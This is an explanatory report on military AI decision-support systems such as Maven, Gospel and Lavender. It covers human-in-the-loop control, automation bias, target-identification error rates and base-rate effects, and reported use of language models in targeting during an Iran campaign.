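# Military AI for Decision Support, and Why It Is Not Trusted to Decide Unsupervised

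## Decision support, autonomy and the human in the loop

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that gather data and give a human decision-maker assessments, rankings or options. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan attacks and schedule supplies, and many now use artificial intelligence. Commanders insist that people keep the final say. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of such systems, opens with his statement. How much control the final decision gives a person depends on what the software did before it.

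Software may be used only to find possible targets for an air strike. For example, a program might search drone video and mark a two-storey building at the edge of a town because vehicles keep stopping there at night. An analyst still has to work out what the building is, and may conclude that it is a bakery.

If the software ranks potential targets, it might place a bakery fourteenth among 600 candidates. A targeting officer with time to review only 50 opens the bakery's file because of its rank. The officer judges the building, but no person has judged that it deserved attention more than the 550 candidates left unreviewed. If the software recommends strikes, the file might identify the building as a command post and propose hitting it tonight with a particular bomb. The officer then has to check a finished proposal for errors rather than find out what the building is, and checking is easier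 to do badly. If the software orders the strike, it sends the coordinates straight to an aircraft, and the bakery is destroyed unless someone intervenes in time.

The example resembles a real system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Gospel, an Israeli system that uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to nominate buildings, bridges and tunnels as targets. Israel says that a person must approve every strike.

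### Who is in the loop

Software supports a decision when it finds, ranks or recommends. Its output is a recommendation, and the person who accepts, changes or rejects it is the reviewer. A machine's decision is unsupervised if no person reviews it before it takes effect or can stop it in time. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

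*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies across the targeting cycle, the sequence of finding, checking, approving and striking a target and then assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only at the strike stage, while decision-support systems are used across most of the cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks him directly, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

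A human is *in the loop* when nothing happens until a person approves. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human *on the loop* watches a machine that acts by itself and steps in to correct or halt it. *Off the loop*, or *out of the loop*, means that no person is involved, as *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains.

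The definition of "in the loop" does not require the human to pay attention. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file without reading any of them passes Baum and Laux's test, since there is no strike without the click. Human supervision "on the loop" can also be nominal. The campaign group Human Rights Watch, which set out the three categories for weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, counted some weapons with a human supervisor as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) pointed out.

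The same machine can also move between categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine a system's category more than anything built into it.

### How advice can settle the outcome

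The formal view that decision support avoids these problems correctly identifies who makes the final decision, but leaves out how the choice reached that person. Wolf writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "by definition have a human in the loop" because the ultimate decision remains with a human operator. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), American commanders similarly distinguish AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike from AI that controls it.

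Suppose a program scores 10,000 buildings and shows an officer the top 100, of which the officer rejects 30. The officer has decided on only those 100, because a cut-off score automatically excluded the other 9,900. The cut-off also hides how many ordinary houses scored almost as high, which is the comparison the officer would most want.

The International Committee of the Red Cross report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written by Arthur Holland Michel, warns that a complex system can merge several analyses into one output, replacing a process in which people took part at each step. In its example, a system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, classifies it as a threat and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. The reviewer can then judge only whether to rely on the system, which gets harder as the system merges more steps. Wood and colleagues add that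 the way a program frames a recommendation can dispose people to accept it. Together with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, this can leave an operator passively approving whatever the system recommends. Blanchard and Bruun call a system used this way a de facto autonomous weapon.

Commanders have never seen all the raw intelligence; captains and majors have always chosen what went into the briefing, so filtering by itself does not necessarily remove human control. But a commander can ask a major why a building is on the list and get reasons that someone else can check. The commander may be unable to get usable reasons from a model that learned its own criteria from data. Blanchard and Bruun's remedy is partly organisational, with people verifying outputs at several stages of the cycle, so the same software could aid the commander in one headquarters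 and effectively make the decisions in another.

### The decision cycle and the demand for speed

Armed forces want these systems largely because they want to decide faster. The standard model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) recounts that the American air force officer John Boyd developed it to explain decision-making in air combat in the Korean War. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what its movement means, picks a manoeuvre and flies it, then starts again from the changed situation. If one pilot completes the cycle faster, the opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already changed.

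Planners apply the same idea to whole headquarters. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the observe and orient phases, where it combines scattered intelligence into a coherent picture. In the decide phase, it can also generate and rank alternative military plans, called courses of action.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco illustrate how slowly headquarters work with the joint air tasking cycle, in which American planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. The cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War, and planners still do much of the work in spreadsheets and slides. One of them watched it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their model for improvement is the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where in 2022 a team of 20, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that had required 2,000 people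 in 2003. These figures compare staffing and don't show how many of the targets were correct.

By 2026, targeting was much faster. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work in parallel, so any one reviewer could have spent much longer on each target.

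Kathleen Hicks, as deputy secretary of defense, said that AI could make commanders' decisions both faster and more accurate. But deciding faster can also make decisions worse. Slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and the ICRC cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience" in support of this. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a faster decision cycle allows more attacks before better information about a target arrives. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds a fundamental tension between exploiting AI's speed and keeping human control within the cycle.

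It seems to me an open matter, though, where the saved time goes.

If software cuts four hours of collating to ten minutes, a headquarters can use the time saved to recheck targets or to strike more of them. The target counts from Iran suggest that much of that time went to striking more targets.

### Five kinds of AI, and how each goes wrong

The term "AI" covers programs that have little in common, and Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of program often does not apply to another.

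The oldest kind of decision-support system follows hand-written rules. Programmers specify which conclusions follow from which inputs, and the same input always gives the same output. The ICRC gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s contained expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules. Rules fail on cases that their writers did not foresee, and very large sets of them become impossible to maintain, but an investigator can find the rule that caused an error.

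Image recognition software identifies an object as a missile because it resembles things that people labelled "missile" in the training pictures, so it makes mistakes on whatever those pictures left out, including an enemy's decoys. The recognition software in a South Korean anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of footage.

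Scoring models estimate things that a camera cannot show, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from reporters' interviews with intelligence analysts, combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. The inference is the weak point, because people who have lost their homes in a war also move often, and better sensors would not distinguish them from members of armed groups.

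Language models produce text such as summaries, briefings and answers to questions in plain English. A false summary can read as smoothly as a true one, and a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Agents are language models connected to other software, so that they can search a database, open a file and send a message in one run. Later steps build on any error made in an earlier one, and the error may have effects before anyone reads the result.

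Real platforms combine these kinds of AI, which makes faults hard to trace. For example, an image model can label an object a truck with low confidence, and the commander's briefing can then describe it as a truck without mentioning the uncertainty.

### From CADET to language models

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. In 1996 the Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, used US Army money to begin work on CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA later paid for part of it. Brigade staff gave the program the outline of a plan, the units on both sides and a digital map. CADET broke each task into smaller ones, assigned units, routes and times, and estimated losses, fuel and ammunition. While planning, it applied rules about how the enemy would probably react and how to counter those reactions.

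In one blind test, nine serving officers graded manual and CADET-generated plans for five exercise scenarios. Teams of four or five officers had typically spent about 16 person-hours on each manual plan. CADET took under two minutes, plus about 20 minutes of review and light editing by a retired officer. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable. This is impressive, but the officers judged only how good the plans looked, and no one tested the plans in battle. With so few judges and scenarios, the result is also weak evidence that the plans were equally good.

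In an earlier trial, eight officers planned with and without the tool. Those using it changed little in its output. The experimenters took this as a sign that the officers agreed with most of the plan, but officers who had not checked it carefully would also have changed little.

DARPA's Deep Green, for which the agency was seeking bidders by 2008, forecast the results of plans instead of writing them. One component, Blitzkrieg, worked out the possible results of a human commander's plan. Another, Crystal Ball, rated those results for likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, presented the best, and updated its picture of the battle from field reports.

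CADET and Deep Green worked from descriptions of the battlefield that people or sensors had already provided. Project Maven automated part of that description. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched it in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, at first by recognising objects in images and drone video. By December, people had labelled 150,000 images for the first training sets. The project's leaders presented it as decision support with a human in the loop.

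Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) dates the Pentagon's use of machine vision in the targeting cycle to 2021 and calls language models relative latecomers. By March 2025 Maven included them too. AI agents came next, with the Pentagon's Thunderforge project. A description quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* calls the project "the first foray into integrating AI agents in and across military workflows". In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop workflows that use agents.

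### Three reasons for keeping a person

The simplest reason to keep a person in the loop is that the system makes mistakes, and a competent reviewer may catch them before a strike.

Another reason to keep a human in the loop is that someone must be accountable for an attack. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC held that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. The law binds the people using a system, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to it. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that if nobody can be held accountable for the harm a weapon causes, the law loses some of its power to deter future violations.

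The remaining reason is moral. Some people hold that a machine should not choose who dies, however accurate it is. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 to giving machines that power and argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians. The ICRC also bases its case for human control partly on the life and dignity of the people affected.

More accurate software would weaken some of these reasons more than others. If software mistook a bakery for a command post half as often as trained officers do, over thousands of cases and in conditions like those of the next war, the argument from error would weaken. It might become an argument against human review if reviewers overruled the software mostly when it was right. The argument from responsibility would survive, although one could reply that the commander who deploys the system can answer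 for it, as commanders already do for artillery. The moral argument would be unaffected. Its critics would say that the lower error rate matters more to the people inside the bakery, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

Most of what follows tests the argument from error, because measurement can help evaluate it. The test must compare AI errors with human errors, and the human record is poor in places. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

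## How a military decision-support system turns data into a recommendation

Palantir, a data-analytics company, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support platform. The system grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to label drone video. In a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define such systems by six functions. The systems ingest data into a single store, generate information suited to each user, and let users build their own displays and reports. They also automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision, share the store with other authorised users, and connect to existing military systems so that nobody has to retype data.

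The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command held licences. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which secures it long-term funding, according to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, with the Iran war driving demand, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

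Ukraine has its own platform, Delta. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven because both gather and sort intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets, though they say national systems differ substantially. Ukrainian forces also received target coordinates from Maven in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

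### One vehicle, from photograph to fire order

A satellite photo of a long vehicle parked beside a warehouse could show a rocket launcher or a mobile crane. Public descriptions of Maven focus on what the software adds, so any account of what information is lost during processing relies partly on inference.

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Sources used for targeting include drone cameras, radar and communications intercepts, and many of them use incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

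People still choose which feeds to connect and where to point the sensors. If no drone flew over the warehouse on Tuesday, when builders used the vehicle to lift roof beams, the data store has no record of it. An officer looking at a screen full of data may not notice that this information is missing.

The software then links records that seem to concern the same thing, such as the photograph, a radar return from the same spot and an intercepted call mentioning the warehouse. Keeping records in a shared store prevents dangerous mismatches between copies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that air planning staff often work from separate copies of a spreadsheet, so a building that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list can remain a target in another's copy. But linking records can also hide where they came from. Two reports that go back to one informant can look like independent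 confirmation when they appear under the same map icon. An analyst who has time can open the originals and check.

Next, image-recognition models search the photograph and draw a yellow box around the vehicle. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst confirms the label or corrects it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

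The system has now labeled an ambiguous picture a "launcher", perhaps with a confidence score. The score is less helpful than it seems, because image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and how often they are wrong in the field is a separate question. The analyst is also unlikely to find a launcher the model missed, because there are too many images to search. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

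A detected object becomes a candidate target when it enters the list for possible attack. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises, staff identify and locate objects, discard those that are not lawful and valid targets, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. A candidate's file contains mostly evidence that the object is a target. The possibility that a vehicle is actually a crane, for example, may be lost unless an analyst writes it in.

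The number of recommendations makes that less likely. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

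Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender also suggests weapons platforms and munitions for striking the vehicle. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one. The same interface can show where civilians are, but the table of times and distances doesn't show who is working in a warehouse on the night of a strike.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably do what planners call weaponeering for aircraft, which means working out which weapons will have the intended effect on a target and planning the mission to deliver them. In their example, a system finds two available pilots and two F-35s that can carry the right missile, but it cannot show whether either pilot is qualified to fire that missile unless someone has entered the pilots' qualifications.

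Once the officer approves, Maven sends the target details and the fire order to the artillery through the Army's existing fire-control system. Drone and satellite feeds then show the result, and the assessment goes back into the data store. Palantir says, in Newsmax, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Consistent with this, a person has to order the strike in the public demonstrations. By that point, though, the officer is looking at a label, a position, a rank and a proposed weapon, and has to go back to the photograph to see how uncertain the identification was.

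Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that this sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports a similar count, "six, eight, ten". The copying was slow and introduced mistakes, but it also put the picture in front of several people, any of whom might have recognised a crane. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that staff may do less of this checking because they assume that the system has already cross-checked everything.

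### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco. She reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one event in the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets.

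The comparison covers staffing and pace in an exercise and a war, but not whether the targets were correct. Practice targets also have no civilians living nearby. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its developers by mission results, meaning the efficiency of targeting. They revised the software in 90-day cycles to improve it, so efficiency was likely to rise.

CSIS goes further, claiming that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no measurement. It is reasonable to expect some improvement in quality, since one current no-strike list is better than several stale ones and analysts who aren't hunting for data have more time to think. Testing the claim would mean giving the same cases to teams with and without Maven and scoring their target lists against what was really there.

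The figures from the Iran war also measure output. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. According to Harper, Stanley said in September that the total was 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At Whitworth's rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could have proposed 13,000 targets in 13 hours.

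So the campaign was more likely limited by aircraft, munitions or the time of the people reviewing targets than by the supply of recommendations. A headquarters with more proposed targets than bombs gains little by approving each one faster, and it could take longer to check a fixed building. The decision to take longer is harder for a mobile launcher, which may drive off in ten minutes.

### What a language model adds

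Image recognition finds objects, and language models work mainly on the text that builds up around them. An officer can type a question about the warehouse and get a paragraph in reply instead of opening perhaps 40 files. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. CSIS relays his account along with unpublished Palantir documents, which describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants, and a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

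It is hard to say how much language models help. An unnamed official in Manson's book credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action, but the scenario was invented and the features were still planned.

A language model that condenses 40 reports into a page may also drop the uncertainty in them, turning a "possible launcher" into a launcher. Partly to limit such risks, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of orders that allies are cleared to read. Both expect fewer hallucinations (statements the model has made up) in these jobs. Reporters have described much broader uses in the Iran war.

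### Claude in the Iran war

Officials have said little on the record about what Anthropic's Claude did. Admiral Cooper's statement and Stanley's declaration refer to AI in general. CSIS quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as telling reporters in March that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic".

Most later official statements concern Claude's removal, which followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior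 Pentagon official said in June that the military had used Grok in the strikes on Iran. By early October the department had told MeriTalk that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during preparations for the attack, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). They said the system also assessed the results of strikes. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

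The Guardian's reporting, cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, adds that Palantir's system recommends weapons based partly on how many are in stock and how well they have worked on similar targets. The system reportedly also uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be lawful. If this is right, the software contributes to the legal assessment as well as the search for targets, and a reviewer could mistake its output for a lawyer's opinion.

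A BBC report of 5 October, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes how analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

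The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, which seems to conflict with Michael's "months ago". Both accounts could be true if the later uses were outside Maven, since he put the department's overall move at about 90% complete in September, but the sources also described Claude as part of Maven.

These reports mostly credit Maven and Claude together, and no public account separates their contributions. Precise coordinates more plausibly come from imagery and mapping software than from a language model. Kane and Chaudhry say roughly 1,000 targets were generated and prioritised in the first day, but the Post's sources described hundreds of targets proposed beforehand, and 1,000 was the number struck. The evidence supports the view that Claude helped sort, rank and write up candidate targets, but doesn't show that any particular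 target originated with it.

### Ammunition and aircraft

Most headquarters work isn't targeting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that similar software could help with much of the rest. Their two examples are ammunition resupply and the planning of air strikes. Neither system exists, so the claimed benefits are projections.

Artillery units that use Maven to find targets faster also run out of shells faster. To resupply them, staff have to forecast demand, find out what each unit has left, place an order and plan its delivery. Maven already holds the planned targets, from which much of the demand can be forecast. Units send in reports on their supplies, with projections for the next 24 to 72 hours, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. With better data, the software could continuously update a draft order for a commander to approve, then plan the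 deliveries much as parcel companies do.

A mistake in ammunition supply can leave an artillery battery without shells during a fight. But the next stock count will usually reveal the mistake, so users can learn how far to trust the software with less risk than in target selection.

The air case is harder. In the 72-hour joint air tasking cycle, planners settle the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins, match aircraft and weapons to targets by about 24 hours before, and issue detailed orders 12 hours before. Adding a target late means taking an aircraft from another mission, which may disrupt the plans for its escorts and refuelling tanker, and then other missions in the schedule. Software can work through these changes quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocating aircraft, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours including human review. Software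 would produce the orders, with their callsigns, radio frequencies and refuelling times, almost automatically. Experienced people would still choose the weapons and plan the individual missions.

The estimate calls for some caution because the 12 to 18 hours come from a 2005 dissertation, though a 2024 Air Force manual describes much the same process. The comparison with parcel companies also makes the software look better than it should, because parcel companies don't face armed attack or deliberate attempts to feed them false information. The study acknowledges the risk of attack, at least for Army supply routes, and notes that the Army is already paying for work on the problem.

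The risks of using these systems include automation bias and a decline in cross-checking. People who hand much of their thinking to AI tools tend to score lower on tests of critical thinking, although this is a correlation, and weaker critical thinkers may simply rely on the tools more. The training data may also not match the conditions of use, as when a model that learned to recognise tanks in European winters has to find them in a desert. The ways models fail are changing as the technology does, and operators generally get no automatic warning when an output is likely to be wrong.

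The remaining risk is that commanders who see software finish the collating in minutes may also cut the staff and hours allowed for judgements, which still take as long as before. A headquarters reduced to 20 people would also struggle if the system went down.

### The data that are missing

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the main obstacle in both cases is access to data. Companies already run software that schedules deliveries on this scale, but the military lacks a current, shared record of its own forces. It has become fairly good at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units in near-real time. Information about shell stocks, driver availability and pilot qualifications is still mostly in local spreadsheets, notebooks or somebody's head.

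The people who hold these records are often reluctant to release them because they fear others will misread them or find errors. A Pentagon review raised the same problem 20 years ago. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to open up its data, but such orders have a long history. Stanley was still describing the problem in September, when he said at the conference Harper covered that the department was "really good" at tactical uses and "not good" at understanding its whole data architecture, including how to connect its logistics and supply chains.

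More computing power won't fill these gaps. A plan can look complete on the screen and still depend on a fact that nobody entered. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples of last-minute questions from their own experience: whether the crews are certified for the substitute weapon and, if half of a ship's launch cells have failed, which missiles are in the working ones. At present, someone often has to call the unit to find out.

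## Errors in identifying targets

Software that searches for targets can flag a mobile crane as a rocket launcher (a false positive), which can get the crane's crew killed, or miss a real launcher (a false negative), which leaves it free to fire. How often each error happens depends on the quality of the software and on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the software examines. When targets are rare, the base rate can matter more than the quality of the software.

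### Why most flags can be wrong

A program can seem accurate even though most of the people it flags are not combatants. Suppose a program scores 100,000 people in a city, 2,000 of whom are combatants. It flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That is 1,800 combatants and 4,900 of the other 98,000 people, so only about 27% of the 6,700 people flagged are combatants.

If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of combatants that the program flags and $f$ the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

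$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5% throughout, the result for 100,000 people moves a long way with the base rate:

| Combatants in the population | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |

So a program that performs well around a military base can perform badly in the town next door without any change to the software.

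Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score at which the program flags a person. In the city with 2% combatants, suppose a stricter threshold flags 60% of the combatants and 0.5% of everyone else. That gives 1,200 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so 71% are correct, but the program misses 800 combatants. A looser threshold that flags 97% of combatants and 15% of everyone else gives 1,940 correct flags and 14,700 wrong ones, so only 12% are correct. A commander who demands more targets from the same evidence is in effect asking for the looser threshold.

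A high accuracy figure can hide these errors. The original program classifies 94.9% of the city's residents correctly because it doesn't flag most civilians, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the program's. An informant network with the same error rates would then also flag 1,620 of the 1,800 combatants but only 245 of the 4,900 others, so 87% of the people flagged by both would be combatants. A second source that drew on the same phone records would mostly repeat the program's mistakes.

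### How often Maven is right

Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Military Times, which attributes them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. They therefore predate the war with Iran and describe software that was at least two years old by late 2026.

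Military Times doesn't report what the objects were, how many images the test used or how long the analysts had. A single percentage also doesn't separate cranes labelled as launchers from missed launchers, so readers can't tell from it how many of Maven's flags are wrong. The analysts themselves got about one object in six wrong.

The comparison favours people, but an analyst may have time for only a small fraction of the images. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a West Point research centre, algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Without the software, nobody would look at much of the imagery. This is a fair argument for using it to search, but gives little support for letting it confirm what it finds.

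Other published figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in December 2017, a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* gives much lower figures for the first generation of models, which detected objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions with under 30% accuracy, and at times under 10%. Both accounts could be right if the trials took place over ground that resembled the training videos. Manson's figures appeared after the 60% figure but describe earlier software, so they don't update it.

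The Air Force had a worse result with an experimental targeting program in 2021. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90%. The program was poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right. An analyst who took the score at face value would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data.

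Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Vals AI, a research institute, tested 14 recent general-purpose models on about 200 camera views of a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, along with real drone footage. Some models repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances and paramedics treating the wounded as targets. They also failed to recognise journalists in press vests and surrendering soldiers as protected. On satellite images of a primary school beside a military compound in the Iranian city of Minab, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of standard trials. Vals AI cautions that its study doesn't measure accuracy in combat, and that such models are still too slow to run on drones. The results suggest, however, that a newer and generally more capable model won't necessarily distinguish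 a school from a military site.

### Jungle, snow and decoys

If most of the tanks in a model's training pictures stood on yellow dust, the model may rely partly on the dust to identify tanks. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

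Smaller differences between locations also make recognition harder. Early in the project, its director, General Jack Shanahan, said that more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals were among the things that made a new location hard for the algorithm, UAS Vision reports. His team therefore spent the first five days of a deployment refining it. Retraining can fix this kind of error, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Recognition is therefore likely to be worst when a war begins somewhere new, which is also when a headquarters may want the most targets.

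Fog or heavy rain hides detail from the camera, and more training cannot restore what the camera did not record. Radar works through cloud but shows less of what an object looks like.

Armies use camouflage to cause false negatives. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden. Iran's fixed military sites may be targets of this kind.

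Decoys cause false positives. Suppose an army has 50 real launchers and sets out 150 inflatable decoys, and the software flags 90% of the real launchers and 60% of the decoys. It then flags 45 launchers and 90 decoys, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong even if it never mistakes any other object for a launcher. A decoy that looks real on camera may still look wrong on radar or in a thermal image, so comparing sensors forces the enemy to build more expensive decoys. But the enemy can keep adapting, and accuracy measured on a test range, where nobody is trying to deceive the software, probably overstates accuracy in war.

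A correct label can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and took the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the strike hit civilians even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, because the software could not identify the people inside.

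### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets, had already sped up targeting by 2021. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. Analysts had previously found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. By another estimate, Gospel produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war, which is hard to reconcile with Kohavi's figures.

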